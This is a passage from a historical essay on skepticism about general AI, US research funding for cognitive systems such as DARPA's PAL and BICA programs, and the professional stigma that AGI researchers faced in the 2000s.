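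Dreyfus often wrote that "digital computers" could not do something when he meant computers programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. Read that way, his argument does not rule out other kinds of program. Shannon had suggested something close to a neural network in 1961, when he wondered about a computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" and spread each function over many components.

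### Peter Kassan's case against AI

Kassan combined most of these objections in *A.I. Gone Awry*, a 2006 article for *Skeptic* magazine, and concluded that human-level AI was a mirage. He wrote for the general public but gave figures, so readers can check his reasoning.

Kassan began with the size of the brain. The cerebral cortex has about 10¹⁵ connections, and he thought a model would need at least 10,000 numbers to describe each one, or 10¹⁹ in total. He compared this with a neural network of three layers, each with 64 units, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer and the output units also connect to one another. He thought such a network could have up to 17 million connections. The correct number is

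(64 × 64) + (64 × 64) + (64 × 63) = 12,224.

Seventeen million is 64⁴, so he seems to have multiplied where he should have added. He used the wrong figure to calculate that the cortex was at least 600 billion times more complicated than any artificial network. The right figure gives a ratio of about 800 trillion, so the mistake weakened his case. But his example was also much too small to represent every network built by then. The network that read checks in the 1990s had about 340,000 connections.

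The 10,000 numbers per connection are a bigger problem, because they matter only if a machine has to copy the brain's chemistry. Kassan did have good evidence against plans to do that. Scientists had mapped all of the about 300 neurons and 7,000 connections in the worm *C. elegans* and studied them for 40 years without producing a working model of its nervous system. This was a serious problem for Kurzweil's plan to learn from brain scans, but it mattered little for other ways of building AI.

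Kassan then calculated that, with one line of code for each connection, a model of the cortex would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows and contain 20 trillion errors. Large software projects often fail, so he put the chance of success at "effectively zero". His arithmetic is correct here. But he admitted that the program itself might be simple, with all the complexity in its data, and then called the difference "unimportant". His argument depends on that difference, because the failure rates he cited come from projects in which people write every line, whereas training sets a neural network's connection strengths.

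Kassan also argued that nobody could test such a system. Even a grid of 64 black or white squares can show 2⁶⁴ patterns, far too many to try. But ordinary software can also have too many inputs to try. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and engineers test it on a sample. Kassan was right, though, that a network has no exact specification and that a programmer can't find and fix a fault in it as in normal code, which is still a problem for people who build AI.

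Kassan used a version of Winograd's sentences to argue that a program would have to understand a sentence before it could work out the grammar, and work out the grammar before it could understand the sentence. But children learn to understand such sentences, so the two steps can't each depend on finishing the other first. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of similar sentences, and by 2019 language models were getting about 90% of them right.

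Kassan's last argument compared AI with flight. Fifty years after the Wright brothers flew in 1903, there were jets and regular airlines, but fifty years of AI, he wrote, had produced "nothing but promises and failures". He counted flight's fifty years from the first success but AI's from the first attempt. George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing airplane in 1799, so by Kassan's standard for AI, a critic in 1849 could also have called flight a mirage.

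Kassan's strongest point was that researchers would not have known what to do with unlimited computing power because they lacked the programs. That was true of everyone in 2006, including the AGI group. It was a good reason to think human-level AI was not close, but it did not support his claim that the goal was unreachable.

### The AAAI panel and research on risk

In 2008 the president of AAAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel of AI researchers to consider the field's long-term future. Its 2009 report is the closest thing to an official view from the period. The panel described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which machines would design better machines and quickly surpass people. The panelists also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. But they agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behavior of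 complex computer systems would be valuable, and some wanted more work on defining an intelligence explosion.

Doubts like these may explain why few people studied the risks of general AI. A young researcher who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to spend a career on its dangers. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann held that ethical concern is a scarce resource that people should not spend on unlikely futures, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett called worrying about AGI an "imprudent pastime". In a 2014 newspaper article, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two physicists complained that there was little serious research on the subject outside a few nonprofit institutes. One of these was MIRI, which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute.

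AI researchers had considered the question before. In the 1972 poll, about half of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs considered the risk negligible, and most of the others called it "substantial". That June, a working party met at Lake Como to discuss what might happen if cities came to depend on systems that nobody fully understood. Michie reported that the group's ideas included auditing computer programs and writing programs that could explain other programs.

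The belief that human-level AI was distant can't fully explain the neglect. McCarthy thought in 1972 that it might be only five years away, yet he believed policy could wait until researchers understood how to build it. The AGI researchers expected it sooner than almost anyone, and most of them wanted to speed it up. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, even the most cited authors gave an "extremely bad" outcome, on the scale of an existential catastrophe, an average probability of 8%. Many researchers apparently thought the danger was real but left it to someone else. Doubt about general AI probably made that easier to justify, though nobody has measured how much.

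### The forecasts seen from late 2026

The people who thought human-level AI would never arrive, or would take centuries, now look the most mistaken. As late as 2008 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that it would happen "in the next couple of centuries". In July 2025 experimental AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI has since helped mathematicians prove new theorems.

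Müller and Bostrom defined human-level AI as AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person. AI probably cannot do this yet, because many jobs, such as nursing and plumbing, involve physical work that robots do badly or not at all. The 42% who said "more than 50 years" in 1972 were right, since nobody had built human-level AI by 2022.

Some researchers now forecast human-level AI within a few years. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg gives even odds of a system that can do the mental tasks most people can do by that year. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Kurzweil's date of 2029, which seemed extreme when he made his bet, is now close to Legg's.

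Many researchers have expected a longer wait. In the largest survey on AI Impacts' list, conducted in 2023, the median date that 1,714 respondents gave for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2047. The median in a similar survey the year before was 2060, so researchers might well choose a date earlier than 2047 if surveyed now.

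## Where did the research money go?

Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss both thought general AI received far too little money for something so important. Voss and Jovanović made the fullest version of this complaint in 2023, when they wrote that work aimed directly at AGI "has not been well funded or promoted". This surprised them, because a million copies of a machine with a cancer specialist's knowledge could work on the disease around the clock. They suspected that no project had ever had both the right theory and enough money.

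In August 2005 a member of an online mailing list reported agreeing with Voss over dinner that there was "very little AGI in sight", and mentioned a new DARPA program on brain-inspired AI. Goertzel (2005), in *Re: DARPA Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures Program*, replied that DARPA had just rejected an application to that program from his company, Novamente, with "zero explanation". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had also turned him down, despite giving his application nearly top marks in every category. He had often won government grants, but only for narrow AI such as language processing. He blamed politics, overworked reviewers and a pool of money that was "so so small".

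The application received nearly top marks, which is hard to explain if NIST's reviewers were prejudiced against general AI. More likely, the agency had more good applications than it could fund. Goertzel wrote that any program of this kind drew a huge number of applicants, and he admitted that the average quality of "AGI-ish work" was not very high. His message is good evidence of what happened to one company, but he was guessing about how the agencies made their choices.

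Budgets can show how much the agencies spent, who received the money and on what conditions, but not how much general AI deserved.

### How funding rules can favor narrow AI

Staff of the House Committee on Science wrote in *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005), the record of a hearing that May, that the NSF's peer review takes in a wider range of views than DARPA's method but "tends to be more conservative". A proposal for a machine that can see, plan and hold a conversation might go to a panel with one specialist in each subject, each of whom knows of programs that do their part better. They could all be right and still miss the point of the proposal, which is how the parts work together.

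Competition probably made review panels more cautious. Between 1999 and 2004 the NSF's acceptance rate for computing proposals fell from 31% to 16%, so an average applicant needed about three attempts to win a grant in 1999 and about six in 2004. Nearly all of the fall happened because applications had doubled in four years, and the NSF was probably making about as many awards as before. But a panel that can accept only one proposal in six has little reason to choose one that its members disagree about. David Patterson, a Berkeley computer scientist who had turned to industry to pay for a new laboratory, said in IEEE Spectrum's *US Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge* that descriptions like "ambitious proposal" now tended to count against an applicant. Patterson was known for his work on computer hardware, so the caution was not specific to AI.

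At DARPA, someone with an unusual idea may have to convince only one program manager. But DARPA's awards usually aim at a specific product, and computer scientists complained that by 2005 it was deciding every 12 to 18 months whether to continue each project. Randall O'Reilly, a University of Colorado psychologist who took part in DARPA's brain-inspired program, conceded that its progress would have been hard to measure. *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind* (Coughlin, 2007), a newspaper report on the program, describes one idea for a test, which was to train the software on one video game and grade it on another it had never played.

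Voss and Jovanović argue that deadlines can push even a team that wants to build general AI into narrow work, which they call "the Narrow AI Trap". The team knows which task the funders will test, and the quickest way to a better score is to write its own understanding of that task into the program. The program then does better in the demonstration but gets no better at learning anything else.

All of this is plausible and fits what Polit saw at DEC in the 1980s, where a two-year funding limit pushed an AI group toward quick results. But nobody seems to have counted how many general AI proposals failed for these reasons.

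### The 2005 dispute over DARPA

DARPA and the NSF together provided about 85% of the roughly $1.1 billion that the US government spent on university research in mathematics and computer science in fiscal 2004. (The US fiscal year begins in October, so fiscal 2004 ended in September 2004. The years given below for US budgets are fiscal years.)

DARPA's spending on computer science rose slightly, from $546 million in 2001 to $583 million in 2004. Over the same period its awards to universities fell from $214 million to $123 million, or from 39% of the total to 21%. The New York Times reported the change in April 2005. *DARPA Comes Down to Earth* (2005) quotes the newspaper's conclusion that DARPA was moving money from open-ended research to classified work and "narrowly defined projects that promise a more immediate payoff".

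The House hearing followed in May, and its chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, called the status quo "simply unacceptable". Anthony Tether, DARPA's director, challenged his critics to name the research he was neglecting, and Boehlert asked two of the critics to answer in writing, according to CRA's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S., Part 1a* (2005). CRA, the Computing Research Association, represents university departments and firmly sided with the critics. Tether also suggested that DARPA might now be supporting computer scientists through multidisciplinary projects. CRA's *Chronicle of Higher Ed Article on Computer Science Hearing, and Some Thoughts* (2005) observes that he had apparently worked this out from university web pages. The Senate Armed Services Committee was also worried, and CRA quotes its request that the Pentagon review the long-term effects of its investment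 strategy for computing research.

DARPA gave a more detailed explanation, with five reasons that CRA lists. They included more classified research, in which universities took no part, and a switch from studying supercomputers to building them. Another was that research into intelligent software had "matured beyond the research stage into integration". Yet in a budget request that February, DARPA had told Congress that "computational intelligence is in its infancy". The two statements may have referred to different programs, but anyone seeking money for general AI could reasonably have found them confusing.

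University funding did fall, but probably by less than DARPA's figures show. IEEE Spectrum points out that the figures left out grants on which a university was only a subcontractor. One of DARPA's largest AI contracts in these years went to a nonprofit institute that shared the work with 20 subcontractors, 17 of them universities or university institutes. The figures also cover all of computer science, with no separate total for AI. House staff complained that DARPA's budget categories changed constantly and did not follow scientific fields.

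Not everyone agreed that DARPA had become more short-sighted. Kei Koizumi, who analyzed research budgets for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, told Coughlin in 2007 that he had seen no convincing data either way. The dispute is also weak evidence that general AI was losing money, because DARPA was starting its most ambitious AI effort since Strategic Computing while its awards to universities were shrinking.

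### DARPA's cognitive systems

In 2002 Ronald Brachman, who later argued for building general AI from separately developed parts, was running DARPA's computing office. Brachman and Lemnios (2002) announced in *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision* that the office wanted to build "systems that know what they're doing". These systems would learn from experience, take advice, explain their actions and cope with surprises. In his speech *Systems That Know What They're Doing*, Brachman (2002) said that computers should be able to "respond intelligently to things they've never encountered before".

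This was close to what the AGI group wanted, but Brachman and his deputy, Zachary Lemnios, justified it on practical grounds. They argued that software had become so complicated that people could hardly maintain it, and that a program that understood its own job might maintain itself. They thought the time was right because hardware would soon match animal brains and perhaps human ones, neuroscience had advanced, and AI was already being used in spacecraft and data mining. They also asked for new program managers, who would have to secure the money.

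In 2005 DARPA gave the research its own budget line, which DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2005) describes as "the next revolution in computing". Later editions show that DARPA spent $145.8 million on it in 2005, $159.2 million in 2006 and $165.4 million in 2007, and budgeted $174.7 million for 2008, for a total of about $645 million.

DARPA's 2005 plan was for much more, with the budget line reaching $263 million in 2008 and $309 million in 2011. But Congress cut $37.4 million from the 2006 budget. According to DARPA's 2006 sheet, $35 million of this came from the project that included most of the research on learning and reasoning. Congress cut another $41.2 million in 2007.

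Much of the money also went to work other than general AI. According to DARPA's 2007 sheet, $58.2 million in 2006 went to work on teams and communications, such as software to help units adapt their plans in battle. Another $11.9 million went to robots that learned to cross rough ground, and $12.9 million went to new hardware designs and systems that could repair themselves after an attack. The remaining $76.3 million, just under half the total, went to assistants, learning and reasoning.

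### CALO and the military assistant

The largest project was the Personalized Assistant that Learns, or PAL. DARPA awarded $22 million to SRI International, the former Stanford Research Institute, for an assistant called CALO, and $7 million to Carnegie Mellon for one called RADAR (DARPA 2003, press release). These sums covered only the first phase of five-year contracts. RADAR was supposed to help busy managers organize email, plan meetings, allocate office space and write quarterly reports. CALO, which SRI named after a Latin word for a soldier's servant, had a wider range of tasks and was expected to help when something unplanned happened. The researchers had to use the software while they developed it, and DARPA tested it every year.

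Nextgov's *DARPA tech chief envisions the future* (2004) compared Brachman's goal to Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*. Brachman told the magazine that DARPA might not need the world's best vision or speech program if it could get the two to work together. AFCEA, an association for people in military communications, later made a better comparison, likening PAL to Radar O'Reilly, the clerk in *M\*A\*S\*H* who anticipates his commander's requests.

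By the end of 2007 an assistant could learn a user's activities, interests and priorities. It used this knowledge to prepare briefings, sort email and find relevant documents. According to DARPA's 2008 sheet, it had also worked on real data from the US Strategic Command. DARPA then began moving the technology into military command systems. *Cognitive Robotics* (2014) dates CALO from 2003 to 2008, but DARPA kept funding the wider program, PAL, which received $27.3 million in 2009 and $26.3 million in 2010. DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2010) requested $16.3 million for 2011, and the 2011 edition records the program's completion. The yearly figures for 2004 to 2008 total about $200 million, though some of the earlier ones may include related work. SRI also spun off a company from this research, Siri, which Apple bought in 2010.

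PAL was broader than an expert system but well short of general AI. It combined language, reasoning, learning and planning in one system and was meant to improve with use, as critics of narrow AI had wanted. But it was designed for an office or a command post. Nobody planned to test whether it could learn chess or bookkeeping, and a better email sorter could improve its test results as much as a better general learning method could.

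Two smaller programs had aims closer to general AI. Integrated Learning, which cost $15.7 million in 2007, produced systems that could learn a military planning task from a single demonstration by an expert, and DARPA had them compete against human novices. In Bootstrapped Learning, a person would teach a computer a series of increasingly difficult concepts, using the kinds of lessons and manuals that people learn from. DARPA wanted a single system that people could teach three quite different subjects, which is close to the teachable machine that Nilsson proposed in 2005. It budgeted $21 million for Bootstrapped Learning over three years, about a fifth of what it budgeted for PAL in the same period.

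### The brain program that ended early

The DARPA program that rejected Goertzel was called Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA). In its call for proposals, DARPA expressed views much like Minsky's. It wrote that AI had "fallen short of the grand vision of integrated, versatile, intelligent systems", and it wanted models of human thought that could eventually "approach human cognitive performance in a wide range of situations".

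The first phase began in October 2005. Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience* names 15 participating institutions, including MIT, Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta. Coughlin puts the budget at about $9.5 million, or roughly $630,000 per institution. The institutions had to produce theories and designs. A second phase, to build and test the software, would have cost $50 million to $100 million over five years.

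The people involved disagreed about what they were trying to build. O'Reilly told Neurology Reviews that the long-term goal was "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem", after which machines could do virtually anything people did. David Gunning, who managed the program, told the same magazine the goal was "not to create general computer systems that think like humans". He wanted systems that were very good at particular applications and could apply some of what they learned to similar situations. Gunning had more say over DARPA's spending, so his description is probably the better guide to what it would have funded. He may also have deliberately promised little, because DARPA's grand AI plans had disappointed people before.

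DARPA planned to test the designs with a "cognitive decathlon" of separate skills, such as vision and memory, and with harder problems that needed several skills at once. It also planned to compare brain-inspired programs with traditional AI. But most teams had only designs by the end of the first phase.

One of these designs is in George Mason University's *An Integrated Self-Aware Cognitive Architecture* (2008). It stores knowledge in "schemas", which can stand for an object, a rule or an action. When the system uses a schema, it attaches a copy to a mental state such as "I-Now" or "I-Next" to keep its current beliefs separate from its expectations. The report describes how a robot might learn the phrase "to the right of the pillar". A person tells it to face the pillar and memorize the distance, then turn right slowly until the pillar is no longer straight ahead. The target location is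 now in front of the robot, at the memorized distance. The robot turns these instructions into a reusable schema.

The researchers wrote that their design was capable of "human-like cognition, learning and social behavior", but they had built only a prototype of its core parts. Their last chapter explains how the design would fit into BICA's second phase, which DARPA had canceled by the time the chapter came out in March 2008.

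Participants had heard rumors of the cancellation in late 2006 but no official announcement, and Gunning confirmed it to Coughlin in an email the following March. A DARPA spokeswoman blamed "changing priorities" and said the agency reviewed its programs every 18 months, looking at resources and technical progress. The cuts by Congress may well have contributed, because the second took effect at about the time the rumors began. But DARPA still had $165.4 million for cognitive systems in 2007, of which it gave $39.2 million to PAL, so it could have chosen to keep BICA going.

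The researchers' next steps support part of Goertzel and Voss's complaint. O'Reilly used Navy funding to continue working on vision and navigation. Mark Gluck, a neuroscientist at Rutgers, looked for grants to study the brain's memory circuits. Both could still get funding for part of the problem, but O'Reilly believed that only DARPA would pay people from so many fields to work on all of it.

DARPA told Coughlin it would ask Congress for more money for cognitive systems in later years. At the time, it planned to spend $236 million on them in 2013. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013) lists only $30.4 million for that year and no planned spending after 2014. Some of the research had moved to other budget lines, so spending fell by less than these figures suggest.

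The European Union also paid for research on cognitive systems under its 2002–2006 research program. One of the projects, RobotCub, built iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot for studying how a machine might learn through its body, as infants do. Its aims were close to those of Brooks's Cog, and both projects studied one aspect of general intelligence more than they tried to build a complete mind.

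### Companies and donors

Private companies do not have to publish their accounts, so most of the evidence about early AGI companies comes from their founders. Goertzel's first was Webmind. According to the publisher's note in Goertzel and Pennachin's AGI book, Pennachin worked there from 1998 to 2001, and his projects included data mining and information retrieval as well as AI. By 2006 Goertzel was running two firms, Novamente and Biomind. In his 2005 message he called progress on general AI with the money he had "unpleasantly slow" and complained that writing proposals took time he would rather have spent on research.

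Voss could pay for more of the work himself. Faggella recounts in *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?* that Voss sold a software company he had listed on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange and spent ten years studying intelligence. He then started Adaptive AI, which took five years to get going and sold systems that answered companies' phone calls. Voss found that serving customers pushed the technology toward narrow AI, because "hardcoding human knowledge" always got good results more quickly and cheaply. He therefore used the profits to pay for research at a separate company, AGI Innovations.

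Voss's experience gives some reason to doubt that more money would have solved the problem. His customers paid for answered phone calls and did not care how general the software was. Goertzel had the same difficulty with his government contracts. Both men had to spend much of their time on narrow AI to pay for the research they wanted to do.

Hawkins, already known for the PalmPilot handheld computer, founded Numenta in 2005 to develop his theory of the brain. Numenta also won a place in DARPA's BICA program, so the agency was willing to support at least one small company with an unusual theory.

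The Singularity Institute depended on donations. In these years it mostly wrote about the theory and risks of advanced AI, so even a large donation to it would have added little to the money for building general AI.

### Was general AI starved or renamed?

| Recipient or program | Years | Amount | Relation to general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA computer science | 2001–2004 | $546 million a year, rising to $583 million | Mostly unrelated | House Committee on Science |
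| University share of the above | 2001–2004 | $214 million a year, falling to $123 million | Mostly unrelated | House Committee on Science |
| NSF spending on general AI | 1998–2008 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| DARPA cognitive systems | 2005–2008 | About $645 million in total | About half on assistants, learning and reasoning in 2006 | DARPA |
| PAL, including CALO (part of the above from 2005) | 2004–2008 | About $200 million in total | Broad, but limited to office and command work | DARPA |
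| Bootstrapped Learning | 2007–2009 | $21 million in total | Close | DARPA |
| BICA, first phase | 2005–2007 | About $9.5 million in total | Close, though only designs | Coughlin |
| BICA, second phase | Canceled | $50–100 million planned | Close | Coughlin |
| EU cognitive systems | From 2002 | Unknown | Partly related | None |
| Webmind | 1998–2001 | Unknown | Mixed with commercial work | None |
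| Novamente | 2000s | Unknown | Direct | None |
| Adaptive AI | 2000s | Unknown | Mixed with commercial work | None |
| Numenta | From 2005 | Unknown | Direct, through brain theory | None |
| Singularity Institute | From 2000 | Unknown | Mostly theory and risk | None |

The complaint about money is partly right. Novamente, which called its work AGI, failed to get money from the program that suited it best. But after 2002 DARPA spent large sums on "cognitive systems" research, which had some of the same aims. Most of this went to established laboratories and researchers, such as John Laird of Soar, who worked on BICA. Goertzel and Pennachin thought Soar had retreated from general AI, so they might not have counted a grant to Laird as money for general AI.

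DARPA's whole budget was about $3 billion a year. In 2006, about 2.5% of that went to cognitive systems work on assistants, learning and reasoning. BICA alone received about 0.3%. The effort therefore looks nearly eight times larger if one counts everything that might contribute to a complete mind rather than only attempts to design one.

The claim that general AI had almost no public money could have been true in 2000 and out of date by 2006, when the first AGI book appeared. Brachman announced his plans in late 2002, after Minsky, Brooks and others had been complaining for years, and DARPA's detailed figures for cognitive systems begin in 2004.

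Projects were also funded for different lengths of time. DARPA paid for PAL for about eight years, during which the researchers could show their sponsors a program that sorted email and prepared briefings. BICA's researchers had about 14 months and ended with designs, a set of tests and very little software to run the tests on.

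## What did working on general AI do to a career?

When DARPA canceled BICA, Randall O'Reilly and Mark Gluck already had university posts and could look for other grants. Haigh found no sign that established AI faculty left in large numbers after the 1980s boom, but he writes in Communications of the ACM that scarcer grants reduced opportunities for students and postdocs. If doubts about general AI damaged careers, those most at risk were probably people without permanent jobs.

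### How doubt could shrink a field

The Wikipedia article *AI winter* describes a slump as a chain reaction that starts with pessimism among researchers and spreads to the press. A similar chain reaction could happen inside universities without any press coverage. A student who wants to build a thinking machine needs a supervisor who will accept the topic, and then has to publish papers, get hired, and win grants to pay students of their own. Anyone who fails at one of these steps trains no students, so the next students have fewer supervisors to choose from.

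Small disadvantages add up. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a student of general AI is 20% less likely than a similar student of data mining to get through each of the four steps (finding a supervisor, publishing, getting hired and winning grants). The student's chance of ending up with a research group is then

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

times the data miner's. If the next generation faces the same odds, the figure falls to 0.41², or about a sixth. No supervisor or hiring committee has to be especially hostile for this to happen. But the calculation assumes that newcomers all learn from people already in the field, and some came to general AI from elsewhere.

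A field can also shrink for good reasons. A student who spends a year on general AI, gets nowhere and switches to speech recognition may have made a sensible choice. That student looks the same in a count of doctorates as one who switched because they feared they would never find a job.

### The "lunatic fringe"

The best-known description of the stigma comes from Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who probably came up with the name AGI. On the company's podcast, *DeepMind* (2022), he recalled that other researchers had regarded AGI as "lunatic fringe" a decade or so earlier. He said that several times people he was talking to had rolled their eyes and left, and that some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind.

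The episode came out in February 2022, so Legg was talking about roughly 2010 to 2012. The Wikipedia biography *Shane Legg* uses almost the same phrase about the early 2000s, when he and Goertzel were popularizing the term. People may well have reacted to him the same way in both periods. But Wang thought the subject had become less taboo between 2004 and 2007, and if Legg remembers correctly, many researchers still hadn't changed their minds several years later.

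It is also unclear whether people were rolling their eyes at Legg's goal or at his dates, since both were unusual. While working as a software engineer, he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028. He told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both "thought I was pretty crazy having that prediction." Someone could dismiss that date and still think general AI was worth working on.

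Nils Nilsson made this distinction in his history of AI (2010). He called some of Kurzweil's predictions "rather outlandish" and noted that the idea of a singularity, a point at which machines improve themselves at runaway speed, had met with "much derision". But in the same chapter he wrote that people would achieve human-level AI, probably within the century, and he evidently did not consider this a fringe view.

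### Nilsson on respectability

Nilsson thought his colleagues had become timid. Nick Bostrom quotes him in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Santilli reproduces on a personal website. Nilsson had heard researchers argue that AI, once criticized for its "flossiness", had made solid progress and should not risk its respectability. He believed this attitude had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers" and pushed them toward programs that help people think, and away from trying to mechanize human-level intelligence. Bostrom adds that Minsky, McCarthy and Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory until 1997, had expressed similar views.

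Nilsson's account is better evidence than Pennachin and Goertzel's comparison with perpetual motion, because he belonged to the mainstream and was reporting what colleagues had told him. But he named none of them and wrote only of "some" researchers, who were also worried about the field's reputation. He doesn't mention anyone losing a job or a grant in the passage, so it is evidence of caution more than of punishment.

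In *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks recalls that the goal of human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to AI for 60 years. If he is right, the stigma did not stop ambitious people from entering the field. It could still have changed what they worked on after they joined, but so could discovering how hard the problem was.

### Avoiding the words "artificial intelligence"

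Press reports in 2005 described computer scientists who had avoided the words "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like dreamers. By then the term's reputation was recovering. That October, five robot vehicles finished a race through the Nevada desert. BillK (2005), in *Any progress towards AI at all?*, forwarded a New York Times article about the race by John Markoff to a mailing list. Markoff wrote that AI had "overpromised and underdelivered" for decades, but that researchers such as Sebastian Thrun, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, were now talking about an AI spring. John McCarthy told him that only the interest of journalists and investors had "fluctuated wildly", and that the research had continued throughout with steady support from government agencies, especially DARPA.

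Companies had renamed expert systems, as Senator and Haigh both describe, and researchers did much the same. AAAI titled a 1995 policy report *The Role of Intelligent Systems in the National Information Infrastructure*, though it kept "Artificial Intelligence" in its own name. Haigh thinks neural network researchers preferred the name "machine learning" partly because of the stigma left by the AI winter and partly because symbolic AI dominated AAAI, so they felt more at home elsewhere. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, chair of the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists onto its program committee and found few who were interested. They already had a large conference of their own, so they may have seen no reason to join his.

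The goal of general AI had a bad reputation separate from that of the name "AI". Someone with a working speech recognition program could call it something else and sell it to the same customers, but someone who wanted to build a machine as versatile as a person couldn't describe the project without revealing that goal. DARPA came closest to getting around this when it spent hundreds of millions of dollars on "cognitive systems", and even then David Gunning, who managed BICA, denied that he was trying to build general systems that thought like people.

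Nilsson's cautious colleagues were proud of AI, not ashamed of its name, and did not want grand promises to spoil what it had become. A better reputation for AI could have made general AI less welcome, because the field had more to lose. The AGI group also kept the supposedly embarrassing name and added "general" to it. Wang writes that many of its members consider AGI simply the original AI, with the extra letter to distinguish it from work on specific problems.

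### Could a student write a thesis on general AI?

Legg went back to university in 2003, at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland. His supervisor was Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. Legg gave his thesis a provocative title, "Machine Super Intelligence", and it won a notable prize.

The thesis proposed a way of measuring intelligence in any machine. The machine's score is

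score = sum of (2⁻ᴷ × V) over all environments,

where V is how well the machine does in an environment, such as a game or a maze, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. Legg acknowledged in an interview with Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that nobody can compute the score exactly, and that the weights depend on which kind of computer runs the programs, for which there is no single right choice. He also discussed a more practical test, in which a machine fills in missing words in a text. Research like this needs no robots and no team of programmers, so a student could do it on an ordinary stipend while larger projects were struggling for grants.

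Finding a supervisor was probably harder. Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, two of the dozen or so contributors to the first AGI book, both worked in Lugano, Switzerland. A student who could not move there had few others in that group to choose from. Anyone who counted Soar as general AI could also apply to John Laird at the University of Michigan.

Researchers could also choose a part of the problem that already had academic standing, such as expressing common sense in formal logic. In slides from 2004, McCarthy listed more than 20 people, including himself and Nilsson, who had worked on this since 1958. He called logic the most awkward approach to AI, "except for all the others that have been tried." A thesis on a new logic could contain theorems, which an examiner could check without taking a position on whether machines could think.

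Some professors also had intellectual reasons to steer students away from general AI. Nilsson reports that Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, rejected human-level AI as a research goal. They pointed out that airplanes fly without imitating birds, that programs already outdid people at many tasks, and that "human cognition is not in short supply". Nilsson replied that employers would always want machines that cost less than workers, and that scientists would keep building models of the brain to understand it. A student whose supervisor agreed with Hayes and Ford would have ended up on another topic regardless of any concern about reputation.

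### Papers and jobs

Established researchers could publish on general AI. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) predicted in *AI Magazine* that the field would soon return to programs of "general, humanlike competence", which would use specialized programs as tools, as people do. In 2002 Laird published "Research in Human-Level AI Using Computer Games" in *Communications of the ACM*, the main magazine for American computer scientists. He argued that researchers who used robots had to spend their time on sensing and movement, while games offered cheap and reliable worlds for studying thinking. The following year Edward Feigenbaum called computational intelligence "the manifest destiny of computer science" and wanted it to inspire generations of students.

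So the subject was not banned, but all three men already had secure reputations. An editor who published a former AAAI president's essay on general intelligence might still have rejected a student's paper on it. Nobody seems to have counted how many such papers journals rejected.

The evidence on hiring is just as thin. MIT put Rodney Brooks in charge of its AI laboratory in 1997, when he was working on Cog and had been criticizing the field for years. Legg, who wrote his thesis on superintelligence, got a postdoctoral position at University College London. These cases show that working on general AI did not always end a career, but Brooks was an established professor with other achievements, and Legg was an unusually strong student.

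Relying on accounts from people who succeeded, like Legg, distorts the picture in two ways. People who wrote a thesis on thinking machines, failed to get an academic job and left the field are rarely interviewed, so the worst damage to careers may be missing from the record. Founders of successful companies also often like to recall that nobody believed in them, so Legg's account may exaggerate how widespread the hostility was.

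### Moving to companies, and starting a conference

Companies hired many AI researchers, usually to build something useful. Peter Norvig, the textbook author, became director of research at Google. Goertzel (2007), in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, repeats Norvig's story about a planning spreadsheet at the company. Norvig extended its dates far enough to enter "Human-level intelligence" for 2030. Within an hour, a colleague had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later. Norvig described himself as a builder of useful tools, and Goertzel suspected that a date 23 years away was his way of calling the goal "Somebody else's problem!"

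Everyone in this story feels free to mention human-level AI, but they treat it as a joke and then presumably go back to work on search. An able young researcher at Google in 2007 could get good pay, plenty of data and millions of users without taking a position on general AI. Such jobs could have drawn away as many people as any stigma did, which fits Roger Schank's complaint in 1984 that companies offered easier and more attractive work.

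The AGI group tried to make general AI a field in which people could have careers. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg says that he was thinking of "a field of study" when he proposed the term, and that people only later started asking when "AGI" would arrive. The group's annual conference (from 2008), journal (from 2009) and society gave the subject some of the usual institutions of an academic field.

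Young researchers in general AI benefited from having their own conferences and journal. Reviewers at an AGI conference would not reject a paper simply for being about general intelligence, and its author could meet most of the people in the world who worked on the same subject. But a hiring committee in an ordinary computer science department might give little credit for papers in a new journal it had never heard of, and the AGI group had few professorships of its own to offer.

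The work did help keep the subject going. Wang lists several research books by participants, including Joscha Bach's 2009 book on a theory of motivated thinking and Laird's 2012 book on Soar. Laird's inclusion also shows that it was easy to move between general and mainstream AI, at least for someone with a professorship in mainstream AI.

### DeepMind

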